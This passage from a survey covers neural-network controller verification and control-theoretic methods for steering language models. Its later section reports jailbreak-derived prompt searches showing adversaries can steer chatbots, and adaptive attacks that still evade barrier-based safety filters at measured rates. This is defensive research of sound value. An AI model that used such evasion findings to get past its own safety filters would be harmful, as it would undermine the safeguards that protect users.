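If none of the enclosures contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for that period. If one does, the loop may still be safe, because an enclosure also contains states that the loop never reaches. Most tools then run simulations to look for a real violation.

The enclosures can grow very quickly because they allow for combinations of state and input that never occur. For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the rule u = −0.5x, an initial state between −1 and 1 gives an input between −0.5 and 0.5. If the analysis treats these ranges as independent, it allows a state of 1 with an input of +0.5, so the next state could be as large as 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. After ten steps the enclosure extends to about 200 in each direction, while the true states are within 0.03 of zero.

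Modern tools avoid much of this error by keeping the input as a function of the state. A network usually has no single linear formula, but a tool can bound its output between two parallel lines, such as −0.5x − 0.03 and −0.5x + 0.03. The next state is then within 0.03 of 0.7x. Errors from earlier steps shrink by 30 percent at each step, so the enclosure settles at 0.1 on either side of zero. With the same 0.03 added per step, the enclosure would be wider in a loop that shrinks errors more slowly.

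### Bounds and branching

The simplest way to bound a network's output is *interval arithmetic*, which tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each neuron. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 0 and 2. But the sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1. Splitting the range of x at zero removes the error. On each half, one neuron is always 0 and the other runs from 0 to 1, so the bounds become 0 and 1.

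*Branch-and-bound* repeats such splits until the bounds are tight enough to give an answer, as the solver dReal does. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. Splitting each axis into ten pieces gives ten thousand boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve, which would take more than 11 days to check at a million boxes per second. Verifiers therefore split only where necessary, and tighter bounds reduce the number of splits.

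*Linear bound propagation* gives tighter bounds by placing each neuron's output between two lines. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, then relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper lines sum to (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, and two lower lines with the same α sum to 0. These bounds are exact without splitting because the lines preserve the relation between the two neurons. In larger networks, some error remains and the verifier still has to branch.

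The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two techniques on graphics processors and tunes the slopes α to tighten the bounds. It came first among the seven tools ranked by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, an annual contest in verifying networks without a plant. It can split either the inputs or the neurons, treating each neuron's on and off cases separately. For a controller with few inputs, splitting the inputs usually works better.

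### Collision-avoidance networks

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for typical certified avionics. As an experiment, engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

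*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programming to prove properties of these networks. The solver first treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, then repairs the pairs that don't match. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only after several failed repairs, and splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. The solver took about eight hours in total to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Of the other nine properties, it found a counterexample to one and ran out of time on another.

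These properties concern a single output of the network. They don't show that the aircraft avoids a collision, which also depends on how it turns and on the advice that follows. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They changed the system by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can run it on each of them, whatever its size or design. They also worked backwards from the collisions, one second at a time, to see whether any could follow from a permitted starting state, which avoids analysing encounters that could never end in a collision.

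The assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, the search took less than a minute to find collisions, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. These collisions also occurred when the encounters were replayed without rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

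Random testing would have been misleading. Developers had previously evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches averaged 17 collisions, all with the protected aircraft flying at 452 feet per second or slower. Bak and Tran's own method found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches averaged 0.07 collisions.

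The proof succeeded for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and it required 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. It covers only the version with rounding, which designers could build if they accepted slightly coarser control. It checks for collisions only once per second.

### The 2026 competition

Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks in closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) give the latest results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published in July. Four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. Three of them, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, analysed controllers that update at fixed intervals. Their times on some of the problems, in seconds, were:

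| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, training on sets | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
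| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

Verifying the quadrotor took far fewer than the million million boxes calculated earlier. CORA did not have to split the starting set, because it uses *polynomial zonotopes*, curved shapes that follow the true reachable set more closely than boxes do. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts. The problem is also easier than its 12 variables suggest. The quadrotor starts with all its angles and rotation rates at exactly zero, so only six variables differ between starting states, and the proof covers only five seconds of flight.

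The number of variables is often a poor guide to difficulty. The spacecraft docking problem has four variables and linear plant equations, but no tool has solved it for the full range of starting speeds. The speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, so the safe set has a curved boundary. CORA's enclosures also grow too large over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of starting speeds was halved. The survey *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that tools can express among the current challenges.

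Frequent control updates also make verification harder. In one problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so an enclosure has to pass through the network 500 times. CORA verified the loop only when each side of the starting box was cut to 40 percent of its original length, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume.

Another problem involves a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots on climbing and descending. When the pilot was assumed to give a medium response, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved two of the four scenarios safe and found collisions in the other two. With the worst permitted response, only one scenario remained safe.

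The set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are still small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The largest differences in the table come from training. The two controllers for the obstacle-avoiding robot have the same architecture, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

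### Cheap counterexamples, then one proof

A reachability proof covers a limited time. To prove that a loop is stable for all time, researchers use a Lyapunov function V, and many have trained V and the controller together on counterexamples from a computationally demanding solver. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) leave formal verification until after training. During training, a simple gradient search starts from random states and moves towards larger violations of the Lyapunov conditions. Once the search stops finding violations, α,β-CROWN checks the conditions rigorously.

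They also ask for less. Earlier methods required V to fall at every state in a chosen box, then kept only the largest set V(x) < ρ that fitted inside the box. The first requirement demands a proof for states that the certificate doesn't cover in the end. For the quadrotor examples, the gradient search always found violations of it, so training could not succeed. Yang and colleagues require one of two things at each state x in the box, where x⁺ is the next state:

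- V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x lies outside the region to be certified; or
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed κ > 0, and x⁺ is still in the box.

The certified region is then the part of the box where V is below ρ, and it may extend to the edges. For the two-variable loop x⁺ = 0.9x with V = ‖x‖² and a box from −1 to 1 on each axis, the older approach certifies a disc of area 3.14, and the new one certifies the whole square, of area 4. The difference grows with the number of variables. With eight, the largest ball inside such a box fills only 1.6 percent of it.

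The new approach made it possible to certify controllers that can't measure the whole state. Here a second network, the *observer*, estimates the state from the available measurements. The proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. One example is a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle and whose motor supplies at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Another is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hold its height using six distance readings from a laser scanner. Sum-of-squares methods can't handle the quadrotor example because the readings aren't polynomial functions of the state.

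The controllers are small, with two to four hidden layers of eight neurons. For the quadrotors and the pendulum with limited measurements, the main Lyapunov functions are quadratic, so only the controller and observer have the flexibility of a neural network. Verification took much longer than training. When Shi and colleagues, whose method is described next, reran the code for the quadrotor with the scanner, training took less than eight minutes and verification took 8.9 hours.

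### Training on the bounds

Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic shows only that it lies between −1 and 1. A network with its weights set to zero gives the same output and needs no further analysis. Training on individual counterexamples does not favor the second network, because it uses only the outputs.

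Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore minimize the bounds during training. They divide the region of interest into boxes and use linear bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the worst violation of Yang and colleagues' condition in each box. This bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. After each pass through the data, they split every box whose bound is still positive, choosing the axis along which splitting lowers the loss most.

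Another term in the loss rewards a large certified region. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave a region too small to be useful.

For the quadrotor without a scanner, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. By the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 95.6 percent of them. The final verifier started from these boxes instead of the whole region and split the unproven ones further. For the quadrotor with the scanner, it examined 2.7 billion boxes. When the verifier started from the whole region, the same proof had not finished after 12 hours.

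The table compares verification times and the estimated volumes of the certified regions. For the first two systems, it uses the versions with the looser input limits.

| System | Variables in the proof | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 239; 33 s | 505; 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 18.3; 39 s | 20.8; 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle measured only | 4 | 6.26; 94 s | 12.2; 5.3 s |
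| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29; 1.1 h | 54.4; 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor with scanner | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹; 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶; 0.8 h |

The largest gain, a factor of 164 in volume for the last system, is equivalent to making the region about 1.9 times as wide along each of its eight axes. By Shi and colleagues' figures, the certified share of the box shrinks as variables are added, from 88 percent for the pendulum to 1 percent for the planar quadrotor and about 0.1 percent for the quadrotor with the scanner. Some states in the box may be impossible to recover from, so a small share doesn't by itself mean the controller is bad. In simulation, Yang and colleagues' quadrotor also recovered from most states in the box that lay outside its certified region, so much of the shortfall comes from the limits of the proof.

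Certified training shifts some of the computing time from verification to training. For the quadrotor with the scanner, training and verification together took 2.8 hours with Shi and colleagues' method, compared with 9.0 hours with the earlier method. For the quadrotor without a scanner, Shi and colleagues' method was slower, at 1.5 hours compared with 1.2.

Verifiers have kept improving since then. The α,β-CROWN team reported at the 2025 competition that a new procedure had cut the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. The procedure discards the parts of a box where the property already holds and tightens the bounds on the rest.

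### How large the verified loops are

Researchers also verify properties other than a fall in V. *Contraction* requires any two trajectories to approach each other, as they do in the loop x(k+1) = 0.7x(k), where the gap shrinks by 30 percent per step. This suits controllers that follow a moving target, because the proof doesn't depend on one fixed equilibrium. Other proofs use invariant sets or barrier functions. Some cover plants with random disturbances, for which a certificate typically bounds a probability. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 on all of these, and describe asymptotic stability as a relatively strong guarantee.

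The following table shows the verified loop with the most state variables for each method. The neuron counts include observers but not Lyapunov functions.

| Method | What it proved | State variables | Neurons | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | No collisions for a fast aircraft, with rounding | 8 | 13,500 in 45 networks | 32 min |
| CORA | Quadrotor reaches its height and stays there, for 5 s | 12 | 192 | 33 s |
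| CROWN-Reach | The same | 12 | 192 | 58 min |
| JuliaReach | Rigid body avoids an unsafe set for 3 s | 6 | 192 | 7 s |
| Yang and colleagues | Stability with a laser scanner | 8 | 32 | 8.9 h |
| Shi and colleagues | The same, from a larger region | 8 | 32 | 0.8 h |

The verification times are not directly comparable because they were measured for different properties and on different computers. Proving that a property holds for a few seconds from a small set of starting states is much easier than proving stability from a large set. Dai and colleagues' stability certificate for a quadrotor with 12 variables took days to compute and covered only a neural network model of the quadrotor.

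Bak and Tran could handle by far the most neurons because they only had to run the networks. Their method needs the controller to have few inputs, so it would not work for one that reads camera images. For the other methods, progress since 2021 has come mainly from tighter bounds and from networks that are easier to verify. Neither stops the number of boxes from growing. Shi and colleagues expect some systems to have too many variables for their method, and suggest splitting on neurons as well as on the state during training.

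### What the proofs leave out

Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assume that the plant's equations are exact and that nothing disturbs it. Neither paper includes a hardware test. Their condition leaves some room for error because it requires V to fall by a fraction κ at each step. But someone has to measure the error on the real machine, and the error must not push the state out of the box. A region that extends to the edge of the box may have no margin there.

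The competition's pendulum controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that this loop meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse controllers that update continuously. When the same network updated continuously, the pendulum failed to reach the required range in time. A proof for one update scheme therefore may not hold for another, and a delay in the real computer could also invalidate it.

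The laser scanner in the quadrotor example follows an exact formula and has no noise, so the only uncertainty is in the starting state and the first estimate of it. No comparable formula gives every pixel of a camera image as a function of the aircraft's position, the lighting and whatever else is in view. Yang and colleagues name images and point clouds as future work. Most other proofs in this area assume that the controller receives the true state, so they don't need to model a sensor.

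**Floating-point arithmetic.** Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so a network that computes relu(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 outputs 0 when x is 1, instead of 1. Rounding can also affect the verifier. *Reluplex* measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and rebuilt its equations if the error was too large, which makes a wrong answer less likely but still possible. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem for the network because it runs the same calculations that the aircraft would.

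In 2023, Junlin Wu and colleagues published certificates for several neural controllers, including one for a small aircraft with six state variables. Their proof was supposed to exclude only a small region around the equilibrium, where every variable is below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code excluded every state in which at least one variable was that small, so it checked a much smaller region than intended. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training for this aircraft no longer succeeded. Yang and colleagues also point to reported errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' results for plants with more than two state variables.

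## Control methods applied to language models, from 2023

A language model reads a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again, so each output becomes part of the next input. Since 2023, researchers have applied control theory to this loop to study which texts a prompt can produce. They have also tried to steer generation away from harmful text with the feedback rules and barrier functions that engineers use for machines. A language model computes more than a thousand internal numbers per token at every layer, whereas the largest verified loops of the previous section had 12 state variables. Most of this research therefore guards or steers the network without proving anything about it as a whole.

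### State, input and output

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat a language model as a system whose state is the whole text so far. At each step, either someone inserts a token as the input, or the input is empty and the model adds a token. The output is the last few tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, the current state fully determines the next state. Unlike a pendulum's state, this one grows by a token at every step and takes only discrete values.

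The alternative is to treat the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while producing the next token, as the state. The input is then a change added to those numbers. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) class a prompt as *feedforward* control, because its author chooses it in advance and it does not react to what the model writes. They class changes to the activations as feedback, but this is strictly true only if the change depends on the measured activations. The simplest steering methods add the same vector at every token, which is closer to a constant input.

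### What a prompt can make a model write

A plant is *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. Two papers from 2023 examine whether language models are controllable.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) consider controllability only for meaningful text, since almost all sequences of tokens are gibberish. They count a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce that sentence within a limited number of steps. In a conversation, where the user and the model take turns adding tokens, the model is controllable if the user can bring about any desired ending from any starting text.

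Their theorems give a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controlling the last ℓ tokens. The necessary condition is that, for any last ℓ − 2 tokens and any target token, some earlier context makes the model produce the target next. The sufficient condition is that varying one particular token in the context over all its possible values produces every possible next token exactly once.

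The sufficient condition is very hard to meet because, in a long text, replacing one word often leaves the most likely next word unchanged, so two choices give the same result. Soatto and colleagues treat all sentences with the same meaning as one, and then postulate that the model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively one-to-one. Their conclusion that a well-trained chatbot is controllable depends on this postulate, and they point out that the search needed to check such a property is impossible in practice.

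Bhargava and colleagues measured controllability instead. They call a model *k-ε controllable* on a set of examples if prompts of at most k tokens fail to produce the desired output in at most a fraction ε of them. Each example started from an excerpt of a Wikipedia article. A search algorithm then looked for a short prompt that, placed in front of the excerpt, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. With prompts of up to ten tokens, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b gave these results:

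- The search could produce the token that really came next in over 97 percent of 5,000 excerpts.
- It could produce the 75 tokens that the model itself ranked highest at least 85 percent of the time.
- For tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it succeeded in 46 percent of cases with Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

These figures are lower limits, because a suitable prompt may exist even when the search fails to find one. They also concern a single output token, so they provide little evidence about whether a prompt can determine a whole paragraph.

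For a limit in the other direction, Bhargava and colleagues prove a theorem about one attention layer. Suppose the layer should give a certain output at some position. The existing text pulls the output partly in other directions, and the prompt has to cancel that part. If its size is p, no prompt of k tokens can succeed when

p > kγ.

The constant γ is larger if the prompt's tokens can attract a lot of attention, and smaller if the existing text already attracts a lot. With p = 3 and γ = 0.5, for example, every prompt shorter than six tokens fails. The theorem doesn't cover a complete model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

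Controllability is useful in a machine because it means some controller can bring the plant back from any state. In a language model, the same control is open to anyone who can write to the model. Soatto and colleagues conclude that an adversary could steer a chatbot to any state, although they expect that designers can add safeguards comparable to a robot's obstacle avoidance. The algorithm that Bhargava and colleagues used for their longer prompts came from research on *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. *GenCtrl* (2026) introduced a toolkit for analysing the controllability of generative models.

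### Feedback on the activations

Researchers who steer a model through its activations usually start by finding a direction associated with some property of the text. *Activation addition*, for example, subtracts the average activations on unsafe examples from the average on safe ones, then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) interprets this and two similar methods as *proportional* control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. It then adds the other two terms of the PID controller, the standard controller in industry. The *integral* term adds up past errors, and the *derivative* term responds to how fast the error is changing.

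The integral term removes an error that proportional control leaves behind. Suppose some measured property s of the text should equal 1, and without steering it halves at every step:

s(k+1) = 0.5s(k) + u(k).

With the proportional rule u = 0.5(1 − s), s settles at 0.5, only halfway to the target. A larger multiple brings s closer, but s settles below 0.75 for any multiple under 1.5, and at 1.5 the loop oscillates forever. Adding 0.25 times the sum of all past errors to the original rule removes the remaining error, because the sum keeps growing until the error is gone. Starting from zero, s then takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. The derivative term is meant to limit overshoot. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* includes a proof that PID steering reduces both the lasting error and the overshoot.

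*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots. A single PID signal scales a selected group of neurons. The integral term counteracts the model's persistent tendency to return to its trained behaviour, and the derivative term damps oscillations in the robot's movement.

PID steering reduces an error but sets no limit on the state. Linear semantic control (LiSeCo), which Nosrati and colleagues describe in their survey, sets a limit using a linear *probe* for each layer, trained to score the activations for some attribute. When a score leaves its allowed range, a formula gives the smallest change to the activations that brings it back. LiSeCo is formulated as an optimal control problem, but it corrects only the current activations, whereas predictive control would plan several tokens ahead.

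### Barrier steering

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replace the linear probe with a neural network and use it as a control barrier function, which is nonnegative on the safe set and may not fall too quickly near its edge. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

1. Run the language model on many requests and label each response as safe or unsafe.
2. Record the activations of one layer, the 20th, at every token of every response, and give them all the label of the whole response.
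3. Train a network b to be nonnegative on the safe activations and clearly negative on the unsafe ones.
4. During generation, compute b at each new token. If it is negative, make the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the barrier condition, and let the model continue from there.

Suppose there are only two activations and b = 3a₁ + 4a₂ − 5. At the point (1, 0), b is −2. It rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.4 away. The smallest correction that reaches it is (0.24, 0.32), which moves the point to (1.24, 0.32), where b is zero. A trained network has a curved boundary, so the best direction varies from state to state, which a fixed steering vector can't take into account.

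BarrierSteer does not actually jump to the boundary. Let h(t) be the new activations and h(t−1) those at the previous token. The method finds the step u that is closest to h(t) − h(t−1) and satisfies

∇b(h(t)) · u + αb(h(t)) ≥ 0,

where ∇b, the gradient, is (3, 4) in the example. It then replaces h(t) with h(t−1) + u. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. If the activations were already at (1, 0) at the previous token, the correction is α times (0.24, 0.32). With α at 0.01, the value in the main experiments, b rises only from −2 to −1.98, and at that rate it takes 69 tokens to halve the violation. If the activations have instead just moved there from (1, 1), where b is 2, the rule cancels the whole fall and puts them at about (1.48, 0.64), where b is 2.02. At low strength, then, the method mainly blocks new movement towards the unsafe side and pulls back only gently from states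 that are already there.

Tran and colleagues cover several kinds of harm by training multiple barriers and merging them into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them. Two barriers with values of 1 and 2 merge into 0.69 if the smoothing constant is 1. With a single merged barrier, the correction has an explicit formula. On the smallest model they tested, computing the correction took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for an earlier method that searches for each correction by gradient descent.

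They prove that each correction satisfies the condition for the merged barrier, so safe activations remain safe and any violation shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the activations move exactly as u prescribes over a single token. The model actually computes its next activations from the whole text, so the method has to check again at every token.

### Attacks on steered models

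The main tests used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 320 kinds of harmful behaviour for training and 80 others for evaluation. Tran and colleagues built the training data with nine attack methods. They kept a tenth, an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model, for evaluation only. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer:

| | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
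|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the nine attacks | 19.5 → 0.0 | 51.2 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 1.3 | 23.9 → 0.7 |
| Success of the adaptive attack | 70 → 53 | 74 → 20 | 72 → 2 | 62 → 25 |
| Harmless requests refused | 28 → 32 | 20 → 21 | 42 → 43 | 28 → 29 |
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 71.9 → 71.9 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 55.7 → 55.7 |
| School mathematics score (GSM8K) | 74.2 → 73.7 | 64.2 → 62.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

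The nine familiar attacks almost stopped working. The adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, though its success rate varied widely between repetitions. On Llama2, a safety reminder added to the prompt stopped the adaptive attack just as well, but the model then refused 68 percent of harmless requests.

Tran and colleagues write that BarrierSteer preserves usefulness, and the scores for three of the models support this, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half. The strength of the correction does not explain the drop, since the score was the same at a tenth of the strength. Three other steering methods also lowered the score to between 12 and 13 percent, so something common to these steering set-ups may be responsible.

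In a separate test on Qwen, they trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Without steering, 22.8 percent of responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced that share to 4.7 percent on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9 percent.

### Whether the boundary matches harm

The theorem concerns the function b, which is only a network's estimate of where harm begins. Suppose that in the two-number example the text is actually harmful wherever 3a₁ + 4a₂ is below 6. The corrected state (1.24, 0.32) then satisfies the learned condition but still produces harmful text, and no calculation with b can reveal the problem. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended property and applies to activations, not to text.

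One experiment shows how much the choice of boundary matters. When the 14-category test was repeated with linear boundaries, using the same training data and the same rule for merging barriers, the share of harmful responses rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percent. The theorem applies equally to both versions, so the difference comes from the boundary.

On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of the adaptive attack from 25 to 3 percent, but it also lowered the general knowledge score from 56 to 38. The drop in successful attacks suggests that b had flagged many of them at the lower strength and the method had corrected them too weakly, though the model may also have become worse at tasks in general, including harmful ones. At α = 1 the model also refused 77 percent of harmless requests, so the boundary probably puts a good deal of harmless text on the unsafe side.

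The labels contribute to this, because every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe, even those in an innocent opening sentence. This helps the barrier react before the harmful part arrives, but it also makes the network more likely to classify ordinary openings as unsafe. An automatic classifier judged the final responses, and Tran and colleagues cite the same classifier as a source of training labels. Any kind of harm the classifier misses could therefore be missing from both the boundary and the test.

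Anyone with a language model's weights can compute its next activations exactly, but nobody can specify which activations lead to harm. The situation is nearly the reverse for a car approaching a wall, where the unsafe set is obvious and the main uncertainty is how well the brakes work. Predictive safety filters include margins for errors in the model of the plant, but these margins do not correct for a wrongly specified safe set. Nosrati and colleagues conclude that hard limits with verifiable guarantees remain largely unrealised for language models.

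### Keeping a fixed distance

An ordinary barrier filter lets the state come as close to the boundary as it likes, so even a slight error in the score can put it on the wrong side. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require a fixed clearance. Let h be the amount by which a toxicity score lies below its threshold. The filter has to keep h above a margin ε and bring it back to a higher level h_c whenever it falls below that. For this they use the function

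V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h approaches ε. They require V to fall towards its value at h_c at a rate proportional to the remaining difference, which amounts to a minimum speed for h. In their test the threshold is 0.5, ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3 and the rate constant is 2. At a clearance of 0.2, h then has to grow by at least 0.115 per unit of time. Above 0.3 it may shrink.

The filter changes the first token's activations, while the score depends on the last token's. The change reaches the last token through attention, so it affects h only after a delay, as a car's brakes affect its speed first and its position later. Singh and colleagues therefore impose their condition one derivative further on, where the input does appear, and again obtain an explicit formula for the smallest correction. They prove that h never drops below the smaller of its starting value and h_c,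 provided that:

- The transformer behaves as a system in continuous time, with depth in the role of time. Real models have separate layers and sample their tokens.
- The toxicity score is smooth and its slope at the last token is never zero.
- The first token can influence the last in every direction. Someone has to check this for the particular weights, and the guarantee lapses if the state leaves the region where the check holds.
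- The filter updates continuously and can make changes of any size.
- The text starts with a clearance above ε that is not shrinking too fast.

The test used a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the new filter's median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a standard barrier filter. The score never crossed the threshold with either filter. In 1.3 percent of the runs, the clearance fell below ε, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time steps caused this, but have not confirmed it. The new filter needed about 56 times as much control effort as the standard one.

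When an adversary disturbed the filter's input, the score crossed the threshold in 18 percent of runs with the new filter and 55 percent with the standard one. When the disturbance was twice as large, it did so in 65 percent of runs with the new filter and 78 percent with the standard one. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

The margin can compensate for bounded errors in the score. If the filter uses a smooth approximation that differs from the real classifier by at most 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves at least 0.06 on the classifier. Zhou and colleagues allowed for errors in a learned plant model in much the same way. A margin could also cover the mismatch between the classifier and actual harm if that mismatch had a known bound, but neither Singh and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues give one.

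### Language models inside control loops

Engineers have also begun to use language models to help control machines. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys these systems and finds that the guarantees weaken as the model acts more directly on the plant.

The safest arrangement uses the model only at design time. Nosrati and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-R1 for a PID controller for the plant 10/(s² + 2s + 10), with a rise time under one second and an overshoot below 20 percent. It returned gains of 10.25, 48.6 and 1.4. These give the closed loop the characteristic polynomial

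s³ + 16s² + 112.5s + 486,

and the loop is stable by a textbook test, since 16 × 112.5 is greater than 486. In simulation, the overshoot was about 20 percent, right at the limit. The proof of stability is the same whoever proposed the gains. Researchers at Meta similarly trained transformers to write Lyapunov functions. They succeeded on 99 percent of polynomial systems like those in the training data, but on at most 12.7 percent of non-polynomial ones. A failure here costs little, because an engineer can check the function before relying on it.

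Du and Chan prefer to use the language model as a slow supervisor during operation. Every few seconds or minutes, it adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, which runs the plant on a millisecond timescale. They treat the model's weaknesses as familiar control problems. A slow answer is a delay, and a failed call is a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous setting. The limited set of numbers the model can write is a form of rounding, and a plausible but wrong answer is a disturbance. If the conventional controller tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the plant's state should end up near its target. Du and Chan offer this argument as a template for proofs rather than a theorem.

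Whether a wrong answer acts like a bounded disturbance depends on which setting the model controls. In the earlier plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), suppose the model chooses the target and a fixed controller removes 30 percent of the remaining distance at each step. If the target is wrong by 0.3, the state ends up 0.3 away from where it should be. If the model instead chooses the gain K in u = −Kx, and sets it to 0.1 when it should be 0.5, the state grows by 10 percent per step without limit. The designer can prevent this by accepting only gains between 0.3 and 2.1, which shrink the state by at least 10 percent per step even if the model keeps changing the gain. This is harder for plants with several state variables, because switching between controllers can make the loop unstable even when each controller would stabilize it alone.

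Language models can also supply the plans in predictive control. In one scheme that Nosrati and colleagues describe, the model proposes several sequences of inputs for a mass on a spring, a simulation evaluates the control objective for each, and the controller applies the best one before asking the model for more. The controller can avoid poor proposals only if the model has also made a good one. As described, the scheme also lacks the terminal condition that makes ordinary predictive control stable.

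In the most direct approach, the model issues the machine's commands itself, as with the vision-language-action models that Huang and colleagues tested on a robot arm. These models need a separate safeguard, such as the barrier filter used in those tests. Du and Chan report that stability proofs are widely missing for control loops that include a language model, and call this the field's central open problem. Their template requires a bound on how often the model's settings are wrong by more than a given amount, and they warn that the errors may be heavy-tailed, with very large mistakes more common than average performance would suggest.

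## Proposals for a general control theory of AI assurance, and the gaps they name

Each guarantee described so far holds for a particular combination of plant, network and method, and a new kind of network may need new mathematics. Some researchers therefore look for definitions or procedures that would apply to any AI system. Ullrich and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, which is to redefine the basic terms of control theory for systems that learn from data.

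### Data control

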